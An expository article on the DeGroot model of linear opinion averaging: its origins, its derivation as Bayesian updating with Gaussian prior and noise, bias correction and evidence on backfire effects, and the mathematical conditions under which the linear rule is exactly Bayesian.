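# The DeGroot model of linear belief averaging and its Bayesian justification for small signals

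## What the DeGroot rule says and the terms it needs

The DeGroot model describes mathematically how people revise a numerical opinion when they hear the opinions of others. It is named after the American statistician Morris DeGroot, who set it out in 1974. Each person holds a number, such as an estimate of a price or a probability, and replaces it with a weighted average of that number and the numbers other people report. The model is still a standard starting point, and the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) presents it as the first model of opinion formation in which opinions vary along a continuous scale.

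Averaging is easy to do and easy to analyse. To judge whether it is also a sensible way to learn, people usually compare it with Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Bayes' rule gives exactly a weighted average under certain assumptions about what a person believed beforehand and how reliable the new information is. Under many other assumptions it gives nearly a weighted average, as long as the news is close to what the person already thought. A case with one person and one piece of news is enough to show how averaging compares with Bayes' rule.

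### One person and one signal

A person holds a belief θ0 and receives a signal x, a number that bears on the same quantity. The DeGroot rule is

new belief = θ0 + ω(x − θ0)

where ω (omega), the updating fraction, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a woman expects an old bicycle to fetch 100 euros at auction, and a friend tells her 120. If her ω is 0.25, her new belief is 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 105. With an ω of 0 she would ignore the friend, and with an ω of 1 she would simply adopt the friend's figure. Multiplying out the bracket turns the rule into (1 − ω)θ0 + ωx, which is why it counts as averaging: three quarters of 100 plus one quarter of 120 is again 105.

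The fraction applies to the gap between the friend's estimate and her own, d = x − θ0, which here is 20. A quarter of that gap is 5, so she moves from 100 to 105. People sometimes describe the rule loosely as moving by "a fixed fraction of the signal". Taken literally, that is wrong, because a quarter of the signal is 30, and adding 30 to 100 would take her to 130, past the friend's estimate of 120.

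Working with the gap also means that the choice of zero on the scale doesn't matter. Someone who expects 20 °C tomorrow, hears a forecast of 24 °C and uses a fraction of 0.25 ends at 21 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same person goes from 68 °F to 69.8 °F, which equals 21 °C. For the same reason, a "small signal" is one close to the existing belief, even if the number itself is large, such as a report of 10,001 to someone who expected 10,000.

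The weight ω is fixed, meaning that it stays the same whatever the gap, so a graph of the new belief against the signal is a straight line with slope ω. If the friend had said 104, the woman would have moved to 101. If the friend had said 500, she would have moved to 200, which looks doubtful, since most people would suspect a slip of the tongue. Chen and Zaman (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for opinion dynamics models*, write the change in belief as a function h of the gap d and sort models of opinion by the shape of h. In the DeGroot rule h(d) is ωd, and they call ω the DeGroot coefficient. Other models use a nonlinear h, for instance one that falls towards zero when the gap is very large.

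### Where the rule comes from

The idea is older than DeGroot's paper. The social psychologist John French published "A Formal Theory of Social Power" in 1956. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017), French wanted to measure how far one person can control a group and had little interest in learning as such. His model resembles mechanics: when B tries to persuade A, B exerts a force on A proportional to the gap between their opinions, and A's resistance grows with the distance A has to move. A's opinion settles where the two forces balance.

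A line of algebra turns that picture into the DeGroot rule. Let A start at a and end at a′, while B holds b. Let B's pull have strength p for each unit of gap still remaining, and A's opposition strength q for each unit moved. Balance requires p(b − a′) = q(a′ − a), and solving for a′ gives

a′ = a + [p/(p + q)](b − a).

The updating fraction is therefore B's strength as a share of the two strengths together. If they are equal, A moves to the midpoint.

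The mathematician Frank Harary restated the theory as a set of axioms in a chapter of Cartwright's *Studies in Social Power* (1959). In his first version, a person influenced by one other person moves halfway toward that person's opinion, so ω is one half for everybody. A second version replaces the midpoint with ra + (1 − r)b, for any r between 0 and 1, which is the one-signal rule with ω = 1 − r. Harary then let r differ from person to person, which he thought more realistic because experiments had found that people differ a good deal in how strongly they resist influence.

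DeGroot came to the same arithmetic from statistics. Proskurnikov and Tempo trace it to work on how several experts might agree on the probabilities of a set of outcomes. One early proposal defined their consensus as the equilibrium of a betting game modelled on horse racing, and computing it requires solving an optimisation problem. A later proposal used weighted averaging instead. In "Reaching a Consensus" (1974), DeGroot had each expert do the averaging separately and repeatedly. Each member of the group assigns a weight to every member, including herself, and her weights add up to one. The philosopher Keith Lehrer arrived at the same model independently, according to *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020).

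With two people, one round of this procedure is the one-signal rule. If the first person holds x1, the second holds x2, and the first gives the second a weight of ω, she keeps 1 − ω for herself. Her new opinion is

(1 − ω)x1 + ωx2 = x1 + ω(x2 − x1).

The friend's opinion serves as the signal. The friend revises in the same round, using a weight the friend chooses. A friend who held 120 and gives the woman's opinion a weight of 0.1 moves to 118. The two can then repeat the process from 105 and 118, and further rounds bring them closer.

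Proskurnikov and Tempo show that in a larger group, a person's total movement in one step is still the sum of each other person's weight times the gap between that person's opinion and their own. If a second friend says 90 and the woman gives that friend a weight of 0.1, the first friend moves her up by 5 and the second moves her down by 1, so she goes from 100 to 104.

DeGroot's version also differed from French's in averaging whole probability distributions, which will matter for the comparison with Bayes. Abramson describes the procedure in *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper. Each assessor states a full distribution for the unknown quantity, then replaces it with a weighted sum of everyone's distributions. DeGroot noted that the model also covers the simpler case in which every opinion is a point estimate, a single number. The means of the distributions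 change in the same way as point estimates would, because the mean of a weighted sum of distributions is the weighted average of their means.

### Priors, signals and noise

To compare the DeGroot rule with Bayes' rule, we need to describe how unsure the woman is, as well as her estimate of 100. A probability distribution does this by giving a probability to each value the quantity might have. Suppose she thinks the bicycle will sell for 90, 100 or 110 euros, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. This distribution, which she holds before hearing the signal, is her prior. Its mean, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, is 100, which is θ0 in the DeGroot rule.

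The variance measures how widely a distribution spreads, as the average squared distance from the mean. Her prior puts a probability of 0.5 on values 10 euros away from the mean and the rest on the mean itself, so its variance, σ0², is 0.5 × 100 = 50. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 7 euros, and is in the same units as the quantity.

A signal, such as the friend's figure, is usually modeled as the true value plus a random error, called noise. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* applies this model to a forecaster who gathers several rough estimates of one quantity, each right on average and each with its own typical error. Chen and Zaman also allow for a constant bias, as when a friend always guesses too high. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it, so the simplest case leaves it out.

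Their framework uses the noise as the listener perceives it. Suppose the woman thinks her friend is exactly right with probability 0.4, off by 10 euros with probability 0.2 in each direction, and off by 20 with probability 0.1 in each direction. The noise then has mean zero and variance σε² = 120. She trusts her own first guess rather more than her friend's.

Precision is one divided by the variance, so a narrow distribution has high precision. Her prior has a precision of 1/50 and the noise has a precision of 1/120. When the prior and noise are both Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives an updating fraction of the same form as French's balance of forces, with precisions in place of strengths.

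A Gaussian, or normal, distribution is the symmetric bell curve. Its mean and variance determine it completely. The probability density at a given value, the height of the curve there, is proportional to exp(−(value − mean)²/(2 × variance)), so it falls very steeply far from the mean. About 68 per cent of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two. For example, a Gaussian prior with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 gives a price between 80 and 120 a probability of about 95 per cent, and a price above 150 almost none.

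### Bayes' rule for a quantity

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible value of the quantity by its likelihood, which is the probability of the signal if that value were the true one. Each product is then divided by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. These results form the posterior, the distribution a person should hold after the signal. When the friend says 120, the woman calculates her posterior as follows.

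| Possible price | Prior probability | Error needed for a signal of 120 | Probability of that error | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.25 | +30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | +20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 0.25 | +10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

She can rule out 90, since she thinks her friend never errs by as much as 30. The other two prices are now equally likely. The mean of this new distribution, the posterior mean, is 105. Chen and Zaman take the posterior mean as the person's new opinion, and there is a good reason to: of all single numbers, it has the smallest expected squared error. For a quantity that can have any value on a continuous scale, sums become integrals and the same recipe reads

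θ1 = ∫ θ f(θ) ℓ(x − θ) dθ ÷ ∫ f(θ) ℓ(x − θ) dθ

where θ1 is the posterior mean, f the density of the prior and ℓ the density of the noise. The difference x − θ is the error the friend must have made if θ is the true value.

Bayes' rule gives her a mean of 105, the same as the DeGroot rule with a fraction of 0.25, but the agreement covers only the mean. Her posterior variance is 25, half that of her prior, because she has learned something. Suppose she had instead followed DeGroot's original procedure, with a friend whose distribution had a mean of 120 and a variance of 50. The weighted sum of their distributions would also have had a mean of 105, but its variance would have risen to 125 because it retains both opinions, which have different means. A Bayesian justification of the DeGroot rule therefore applies to updating the point estimate, not to averaging whole distributions.

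### What the rule leaves open

DeGroot took the weights as given, and later writers mostly did too. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, observes that philosophers usually bring the weight in from outside, as a measure of something like trust, and finds this odd in a theory that is otherwise about beliefs. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, asks why anyone should revise by averaging in the first place, and judges the practice by the standard of Bayesian updating. The economist Alexander Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, writes that repeated averaging with constant weights typically lacks a foundation in rational learning, though it may roughly approximate Bayesian learning where full Bayesian updating is too complicated. This criticism applies to many rounds of averaging in a network, and a single step could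 still be sound.

Some early evidence also suggests that people do not hold their weights constant. Abramson describes an experiment by Herbert Moskowitz and Steve Bajgier, in which groups estimated quantities such as the share of Purdue University students on academic probation. DeGroot's constant weights predicted the groups' revisions poorly. The weight given to a member's opinion shifted in the early rounds and tended to be larger when that member's stated distribution was narrower. Weights inversely proportional to the variance of that distribution predicted the revisions considerably better.

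In the bicycle example, the woman moved a quarter of the way to her friend's figure of 120. If the friend had said 110 instead, the same prior and the same noise would have given posterior probabilities of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and a posterior mean of about 103.3, so she would have moved a third of the way. No single ω reproduces both answers, which raises the questions of what the fraction should be and under what conditions a Bayesian would use a fixed one.

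## Setting the fraction when prior and noise are Gaussian

If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, Bayes' rule moves a belief by the same fraction of the gap between it and the signal, whatever the signal is, and that fraction depends only on the two variances. Suppose the woman still expects the bicycle to sell for 100 euros, and her prior is now Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10. Her friend says 120. She thinks the friend's errors are also Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20, and independent of her own.

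### Multiplying the two curves

For each possible price θ, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at θ by the density of the error the friend must have made, x − θ. Each Gaussian density is an exponential with a squared distance in the exponent, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The product is therefore proportional to exp(−Q/2), where

Q = (θ − θ0)²/σ0² + (x − θ)²/σε².

Expanding the squares and collecting the powers of θ gives

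Q = Pθ² − 2Sθ + (terms without θ)

with P = 1/σ0² + 1/σε² and S = θ0/σ0² + x/σε².

Completing the square turns the first two terms into P(θ − S/P)² − S²/P. Terms without θ, such as −S²/P, only multiply the curve by a constant, which cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the total probability to one. That leaves exp(−P(θ − S/P)²/2), another Gaussian curve, with mean S/P and variance 1/P.

For the bicycle, P is 1/100 + 1/400 = 0.0125 and S is 100/100 + 120/400 = 1.3. The new mean is 1.3/0.0125 = 104. The new variance is 1/0.0125 = 80, so the standard deviation is about 8.9.

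To recover the DeGroot rule, multiply the top and bottom of S/P by σ0²σε²:

θ1 = (σε²θ0 + σ0²x)/(σ0² + σε²) = θ0 + ω(x − θ0)

where

ω = σ0²/(σ0² + σε²).

The same multiplication turns the new variance, 1/P, into σ0²σε²/(σ0² + σε²), which equals (1 − ω)σ0². In the example, ω is 100/500 = 0.2, so the woman's estimate moves by a fifth of the 20-euro gap, and her new variance is 0.8 × 100 = 80.

### Variance shares and precision shares

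ω is the weight on the signal, but it is easy to mistake for the weight on the prior because the prior's variance is in the numerator. The woman's figures illustrate how the weight is divided between the two.

| | Her prior | Her friend's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 400 |
| Share of total variance | 20% | 80% |
| Precision | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Share of total precision | 80% | 20% |
| Weight in the new belief | 80% | 20% |

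So ω is the prior's share of the total variance and also the signal's share of the total precision. The prior's share of the precision is 1 − ω, the weight that stays on the old belief. The variance form makes sense because σ0² measures how much the woman has left to learn, and the less sure she is of her own figure, the further she should move toward the signal. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the formula in both forms and notes that the precision form makes it easy to see that the new belief's precision is the sum of the prior's and the signal's.

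Someone who swapped the two shares would move four fifths of the way, to 116. A subtler mistake is to use standard deviations instead of variances, which gives a fraction of 10/30, or one third, and a belief of about 106.7.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by σ0² gives ω = 1/(1 + r²), so the fraction depends only on r, the noise's standard deviation divided by the prior's. When r is 1, she moves halfway, as in Harary's first version of French's theory. The fraction falls quickly as a source gets noisier, to 0.2 when r is 2 and 0.1 when r is 3.

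To use the formula, she has to estimate both standard deviations. For her own belief, she can choose a range that she is 95 per cent sure contains the price and divide its width by four. For the friend's noise, a record of past errors is better than an impression. Without a record, she can roughly estimate the noise from the spread of many people's answers to the same question. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Information Acquisition in Social Learning*, asked 137 people to estimate the proportion of red balls in pictures of red and blue ones, and showed each picture for between 10 and 90 seconds. Longer viewing made the estimates more accurate, as measured by the variance of the answers. The spread does not reflect any error that everybody makes in the same direction.

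Lin and colleagues use such variances in the same Gaussian formula, with the average of a person's neighbours' reports as the signal. In this model, people are stubborn because they have looked carefully. They start with a small variance, so other people's opinions move them less.

### How sure to be afterwards

The woman moved 20 per cent of the way to her friend's figure, and her variance also fell by 20 per cent, from 100 to 80. These percentages are always equal when the prior and noise are Gaussian, because the new variance is (1 − ω)σ0². Her standard deviation fell by less, about 11 per cent, from 10 to 8.9.

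Neither ω nor the new variance depends on the size of the gap. In the earlier example with a handful of possible prices, she moved a quarter of the way towards 120 but a third of the way towards 110. With Gaussians she moves a fifth of the way in both cases, to 104 and 102. If her friend had said 100, her belief would have stayed at 100 and her standard deviation would still have dropped to 8.9. She would have had the same standard deviation after hearing 500, which would have moved her to 180, because the model assumes that the noise is exactly Gaussian however large the error.

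She can also work out in advance how much the conversation is likely to change her mind. Liang notes that the posterior mean is uncertain before the signal arrives. Its average is the prior mean, so she should not expect to move up rather than down. Its variance is the variance the signal will remove, here 100 − 80 = 20, so she should expect a move of roughly √20, or 4.5 euros, up or down. A more precise signal would remove more of her uncertainty, so she should expect a larger move. If her friend were an expert with a noise standard deviation of 5, ω would be 0.8 and the typical move would be about 8.9 euros.

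### What a wrong fraction costs

In practice she will get the fraction somewhat wrong, because she can only guess at the variances. Suppose she moves by some fraction w instead of ω. Let θ be the true price and ε the friend's error, so that x = θ + ε. The error of her new belief is then

θ0 + w(x − θ0) − θ = (1 − w)(θ0 − θ) + wε.

She keeps a share 1 − w of her own error and takes on a share w of her friend's. Squaring this and averaging gives an expected squared error of

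(1 − w)²σ0² + w²σε².

The cross term averages to zero because the two errors are independent; if they had a common cause, such as the same out-of-date price list, it would remain and the best fraction would change. Completing the square once more, this time in w, splits the expression into the smallest achievable error and a penalty:

(1 − ω)σ0² + (w − ω)²(σ0² + σε²).

This calculation needs the two variances and the independence of the errors, but not the Gaussian shape.

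| Fraction w | New belief | Expected squared error | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the friend) | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 85 | 5 |
| 0.2 (best) | 104 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.33 (standard deviations used by mistake) | 106.7 | 88.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.4 | 108 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 (split the difference) | 110 | 125 | 45 |
| 0.8 (shares reversed) | 116 | 260 | 180 |
| 1 (adopt the friend's figure) | 120 | 400 | 320 |

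The added error grows with the square of the mistake in the fraction, so small mistakes add little. Being off by 0.1 adds 5 to the lowest possible error of 80. Using the friend's opinion is better than ignoring it only if the fraction is below 2ω. Splitting the difference, which means using a fraction of one half, therefore helps only when ω is more than a quarter, or equivalently when the standard deviation of the friend's noise is less than about 1.7 times that of her own uncertainty. Here it is twice as large, so she would do better to keep her first guess than to split the difference.

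It also matters whether she overestimates or underestimates her friend's noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 20. If she thinks it is 30, she uses a fraction of 0.1, and her expected squared error is 5 higher than it would be with the best fraction. If she thinks it is 10, she uses a fraction of 0.5, and her expected squared error is 45 higher. In the second case she is also overconfident. She calculates a new variance of 50, which implies a standard deviation of about 7, but her expected squared error is 125 and her typical error is about 11.

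### Sources with a known bias

So far the friend's errors have averaged zero. Suppose instead that in four earlier auctions the friend's figures missed the price by −10, +30, −10 and +30 euros. The average error is +10, which estimates the bias, and the errors lie 20 euros either side of that average, which estimates the noise. Four auctions are too few to be sure of either number, but they illustrate the difference. Bias is the part of the error that she can predict, so she should remove it before she updates:

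new belief = θ0 + ω(x − b − θ0)

where b is the bias. A figure of 120 from this friend counts as 110, and she moves to 102. If she made no correction she would go to 104, so an unnoticed bias shifts her belief by ωb, here 2 euros. *How fake news can turn against its spreader* (2025) applies the same logic to disinformation: a receiver who knows the size of the distortion discards that part of the message, while one who doesn't know about it ends up with a skewed belief.

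Liang gives an example in which somebody creates the bias on purpose. In a model by Bengt Holmström, a manager judges a worker's talent from output, which is the sum of talent, effort and noise. The manager cannot see the effort, so she subtracts the amount she expects. One extra unit of effort raises her estimate of the worker's talent by ω on average. If effort a costs the worker a²/2, the marginal cost of effort is a, so the worker chooses a = ω. The manager can work this out too and subtracts ω from output. The worker's effort therefore doesn't mislead her, but putting in less would make the worker look less talented.

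If she is unsure how biased her friend is, she should subtract her best estimate of the bias and add the variance of that estimate to the noise variance. If her estimate is +10 with a standard deviation of 10, the total variance becomes 400 + 100 = 500, and ω falls from 0.2 to about 0.17.

Subtracting a bias can also produce a result that looks irrational. If the friend who overstates by 10 says 105, the woman corrects the figure to 95 and lowers her belief from 100 to 99, even though the number she heard was higher than her own. An observer who didn't know about the correction would call this a backfire effect, meaning a change of belief in the opposite direction from the evidence. Chen and Zaman show that with a positive bias this happens only for signals between θ0 and θ0 + b, here between 100 and 110. At 110 she doesn't move, and above 110 she moves up. The backfire is always smaller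 than ωb, here 2 euros, and is largest when the friend's figure is barely above her own.

The correction also implies that testimony against a source's known bias should be more persuasive than testimony in line with it. If this friend says 90, the corrected figure is 80 and she lowers her estimate by 4 euros, from 100 to 96. If the friend says 110, which is also 10 away from her estimate, the corrected figure is 100 and she doesn't change it. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* reports an experiment in which a political source persuaded people more when its testimony went against its own leaning. The paper's model concerns whether a claim is true, not the size of a number, but its predictions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in average final beliefs across the experimental conditions.

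### Does bias correction explain backfire?

Chen and Zaman use this correction to explain a well-known experiment on Twitter. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group 11 dollars to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and news organisations on the other side. Before and after the month, a ten-question survey placed everyone on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative, a statistically significant change (p = 0.008). Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which was not statistically significant.

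The formula allows two explanations for the difference between the parties. Republicans may have assumed more bias in liberal messages than Democrats assumed in conservative ones, or Democrats may have treated all such messages as noisier and so moved less. Chen and Zaman think the first is more plausible, since surveys show that Republicans distrust the mainstream media. They also suggest that more extreme messages might not have backfired, because they would have fallen outside the range between θ0 and θ0 + b.

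This is an argument by analogy, and they don't fit the formula to the data. It also requires that a Republican pushed to the right by a liberal message think its author's bias is larger than the distance between the message and the Republican's own view. Correcting for a smaller bias would still leave some movement to the left. A bias larger than that distance is easy to imagine when the message is close to the reader's own opinion, but much harder when it comes from a committed opponent. Bail and colleagues say that they could not identify the mechanism or rule out explanations such as hostility to political elites and the effect of simply seeing more politics.

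A later experiment partly tests the suggestion about extreme messages. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2023), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, paid liberals to read outlets such as Breitbart and conservatives to read outlets such as Mother Jones for twelve days. Views on the five issues they measured, including immigration and gun control, did not become more extreme. This lack of backfire fits Chen and Zaman's account, but the formula also implies that sufficiently extreme signals should pull people towards the source, whereas the experiment found mostly null effects.

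Milder exposure usually doesn't backfire either. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the like-minded content that 23,377 users saw by about a third during the 2020 US election. The users saw more from the other side, and none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably.

Corrections of factual claims show the same pattern. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the term "backfire effect" famous in 2010, after finding it in two of their five experiments. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, now calls such effects "extremely rare in practice" and concludes that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, though the improvement often fades. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for backfire in three large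 survey experiments under conditions that theory suggested would favour it and found none. People expect backfire more often than it happens. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, climate sceptics and climate advocates both predicted that 35 news articles would backfire among sceptics, but the articles persuaded the sceptics.

There are exceptions. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2025) had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against the political position each participant cared about most. Only insulting, vitriolic arguments made people's views more extreme, and in one experiment civil arguments softened them. Bias correction could explain this if readers take insults as a sign of slant, but so could anger. *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?* (2026) reports a consistent backfire effect in survey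 experiments between 2018 and 2022 that gave the US public information about benefits of trade, such as new jobs in productive sectors.

*Opinion Dynamics* concludes that moves towards a source are more likely than moves away from it, and that experiments have found no reliable trigger for moves away, including large initial disagreement and dislike of the source. A value of ω between 0 and 1 is therefore a reasonable starting point even for an unfriendly source. Correcting for bias needs separate evidence, such as a record of the source's past errors. Without that record, an observer who sees the woman go from 100 to 99 after hearing 105 cannot tell whether she made a sensible correction or just dislikes her friend. Her response to a second figure would help, because if she is correcting for a bias of 10, hearing 120 should move her from 100 to 102.

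## Checking whether the linear rule is exact

The DeGroot rule is exact when the posterior mean, plotted against the signal, is a straight line. This is true for Gaussians but was not true in the first bicycle example. If two answers imply different fractions, the rule is not exact. Even if many answers imply the same fraction, the next signal might imply a different one, so the woman has to examine the two distributions themselves to confirm that the rule is exact.

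### Dividing a gap among equal pieces

Suppose the woman is sure that the bicycle will sell for either 90 or 110 euros and thinks the two equally likely. The price differs from her estimate of 100 by +10 or −10, as if by a coin toss. Suppose also that her friend's error is the sum of four independent tosses of the same kind. The variance is 100 for the price and 400 for the friend's error, as in the Gaussian example. The gap between the friend's figure and her own is the sum of five tosses, one from the price and four from the friend's error. The five are interchangeable, so on average each accounts for a fifth of the gap.

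If the friend says 130, four of the tosses came up +10 and one −10. The price is therefore 110 with probability 4/5, and the posterior mean is 106, a fifth of the way from 100 to 130. If the friend says 150, all five tosses came up +10 and the price must be 110, a fifth of the way from 100 to 150. The rule is exact with ω = 0.2, the same fraction as for Gaussians, even though her prior allows only two prices.

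The same reasoning applies whenever the friend's error has exactly the same distribution as the price's deviation from her estimate. The gap is then the sum of two interchangeable pieces, so she should move halfway. Chen and Zaman obtain this one half for two Laplace distributions of equal scale by working out the integrals, but the result doesn't depend on the Laplace shape. Two uniform distributions of equal width also give one half, as do two distributions that are lopsided in the same way.

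### The matching condition

Akyol, Viswanatha and Rose (2011), in *On Conditions for Linearity of Optimal Estimation*, give a test that covers all such cases. It uses the characteristic function of a distribution, which for a random quantity U is

φ(t) = E[exp(itU)]

where E stands for the average, i is the square root of −1 and t is any real number. Since exp(itU) equals cos(tU) + i sin(tU), the function consists of averages of waves of different frequencies. For a toss worth ±10 euros it is cos(10t). Two properties make it useful here. No two distributions have the same characteristic function, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of theirs, so the sum of four tosses has cos(10t) to the fourth power.

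Let u be the true value's deviation from the prior mean, θ − θ0, and let γ (gamma) be the signal-to-noise ratio, σ0²/σε². If both variances are finite and the noise is independent of the true value, the posterior mean is linear in the signal if and only if

φu(t) = φε(t)^γ for every t,

and the fraction is then ω = γ/(1 + γ). Multiplying top and bottom by σε² turns this into σ0²/(σ0² + σε²), the Gaussian formula. So whenever the line is exact and the variances are finite, she already knows its slope.

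The derivation is short. The gap is d = u + ε, and the rule is exact if u − ωd averages zero at every value of d. That is equivalent to requiring that (u − ωd)exp(itd) averages zero for every t, because a nonzero average at some gaps would leave a nonzero result for at least one frequency. Substituting u + ε for d gives

E[((1 − ω)u − ωε) exp(itu) exp(itε)] = 0.

Because u and ε are independent, the average of a product splits into a product of averages. Differentiating φu brings down a factor of iu, so E[u exp(itu)] = −iφu′(t), and the same holds for ε. The condition becomes

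(1 − ω) φu′(t) φε(t) = ω φu(t) φε′(t).

Dividing by φuφε leaves the derivative of log φu on the left and ω/(1 − ω) times the derivative of log φε on the right. Both logarithms are zero at t = 0, so φu equals φε to the power ω/(1 − ω). The second derivative of each logarithm at zero is minus the variance, so that power equals σ0²/σε², or γ.

### Which pairs match

A Gaussian with variance σε² has the characteristic function exp(−σε²t²/2). Raising it to the power γ gives exp(−σ0²t²/2), another Gaussian, so a Gaussian prior matches Gaussian noise whatever their variances. Gaussian noise therefore matches only a Gaussian prior, and vice versa.

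The characteristic function of a Laplace distribution with scale b is 1/(1 + b²t²). Its γth power has the Laplace form only when γ is 1, so a Laplace prior never matches Laplace noise of a different scale. Laplace noise has a matching prior at every other value of γ, but that prior is not a Laplace distribution.

When γ is a whole number, any noise distribution has a matching prior, in which the deviation u is distributed as the sum of γ independent copies of the noise. In the coin-toss example, γ is 1/4 and the noise is instead the sum of four independent copies of u. Other fractional values of γ may have no matching prior, because raising the noise's characteristic function to a fractional power may not give the characteristic function of any distribution. Akyol and colleagues show that uniform noise, a common model of rounding error, has a matching prior only when γ is a whole number.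 They also prove that if the prior and the noise have equal variances, the linear rule is exact only if the two distributions are identical.

| Prior | Noise | When the line is exact | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | At any variances | σ0²/(σ0² + σε²) |
| Laplace | Laplace | Only with equal scales | 1/2 |
| Uniform | Uniform | Only with equal widths | 1/2 |
| Gaussian | Laplace or uniform | Never | – |
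| Laplace or uniform | Gaussian | Never | – |
| u is the sum of k copies of the noise | Any shape | Always | k/(k + 1) |
| Any shape | Sum of k copies of u | Always | 1/(k + 1) |

### Cauchy and other stable distributions

Two Cauchy distributions also give an exact line, although they fall outside the condition above because a Cauchy has no variance. Its density is proportional to 1/(1 + z²), where z is the distance from the centre divided by the scale, and half of the probability lies within one scale of the centre. The characteristic function of a Cauchy centred on zero with scale σ is exp(−σ|t|), so the prior's function is the noise's raised to the power σ0/σε. Setting that power equal to ω/(1 − ω) gives

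ω = σ0/(σ0 + σε)

where σ0 and σε are now scales. With scales of 10 and 20 the fraction is 1/3. Someone who puts standard deviations into the Gaussian formula by mistake is, in effect, using the Cauchy formula.

The difference comes from how many equal, independent errors make up the gap. Two independent Cauchy errors of scale 10 add up to one of scale 20, so the gap consists of three equal errors, one from the price and two from the friend. Four independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 10 add up to one with a standard deviation of 20, so the gap consists of five, one from the price and four from the friend.

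A Cauchy prior has no mean, so θ0 here is its centre. Far from the centre, the prior density falls like 1/θ², so θ times the density falls like 1/θ, and the area under that tail is infinite. The posterior does have a mean. Updating on the signal multiplies the prior density by the noise density, which also falls like 1/θ², so the posterior density falls like 1/θ⁴. θ times the posterior density then falls like 1/θ³, and the area under that tail is finite.

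The linear rule gives the posterior mean exactly here, but that mean can be a poor estimate. If the friend says 500, the woman's posterior has two peaks, with about two thirds of the probability near 100 and one third near 500. She thinks either she or her friend is badly wrong. The mean, 233, is exactly a third of the way from 100 to 500, yet she considers a price near 233 very unlikely.

The Gaussian and the Cauchy belong to the family of stable distributions. A distribution is stable if adding independent copies of it gives the same shape again, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Symmetric stable distributions centred on zero have characteristic functions of the form exp(−|σt|^α), with α equal to 2 for the Gaussian, 1 for the Cauchy and other values up to 2 for the rest. Chouity, Hannoun and colleagues (2026), in *On Linear Estimators for some Stable Vectors*, proved that for every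 α below 2 the posterior mean exists and is linear when the prior and the noise share the same α. The fraction is

ω = σ0^α/(σ0^α + σε^α).

Heavier tails make the weights more equal. If the noise's scale is twice the prior's, ω is 0.2 for the Gaussian, about 0.26 when α is 1.5, and 0.33 for the Cauchy.

### What singles out the Gaussian

Apart from the Gaussian, every stable distribution has infinite variance, so among distributions with finite variance only the Gaussian gives an exact line at every noise level. Akyol and colleagues prove the stronger result that if a prior and a shape of noise yield a straight line at just two different signal-to-noise ratios, the prior and the noise must both be Gaussian. A match such as the one between the coin tosses therefore holds at only one noise level, and the line would no longer be straight if the friend became more careful and all the errors shrank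 by a quarter.

The linear rule also stops being exact when she hears from a second friend. Let the price be 90 or 110 as before, and let each friend make an independent error of +10 or −10. Moving halfway is exact with one friend, but suppose two friends say 120 and 100. Only a price of 110 could have produced the 120, so the posterior mean is 110. One friend's gap of 20 from her prior mean of 100 has therefore moved her estimate by 10. If both say 120, a linear rule would have to move her estimate by 20, but the price is still 110. Akyol, Viswanatha and Rose, in *Linearity Conditions for Optimal Estimation from Multiple Noisy Measurements*, prove that with two or more independent signals and finite variances, the posterior mean is linear only if the prior and every noise term are Gaussian.

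Six years after his paper on consensus, DeGroot studied this question with Goel in *Only Normal Distributions Have Linear Posterior Expectations in Linear Regression* (Goel and DeGroot, 1980). In their model, each observation is a weighted sum of unknown coefficients plus noise. A simple case is two friends reporting on one price. They showed that, under various conditions, a linear posterior mean implies that the coefficients and the noise are both normally distributed, and concluded that this result covers most practical uses of such models. Justifying the averaging of several people's opinions as exact Bayesian updating therefore requires, in most cases, assuming normal distributions.

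Someone who wants to minimize the average absolute error, instead of the average squared error, should report the posterior median. Barnes, Dytso and colleagues (2023) proved in *L^1 Estimation* that, with Gaussian noise, the median is linear in the signal only if the prior is Gaussian. The same is true of the best estimate when the penalty for an error is its size raised to any power from 1 to 2. For powers above 2, infinitely many other priors also make the best estimate linear, including Gaussian curves with ripples on them.

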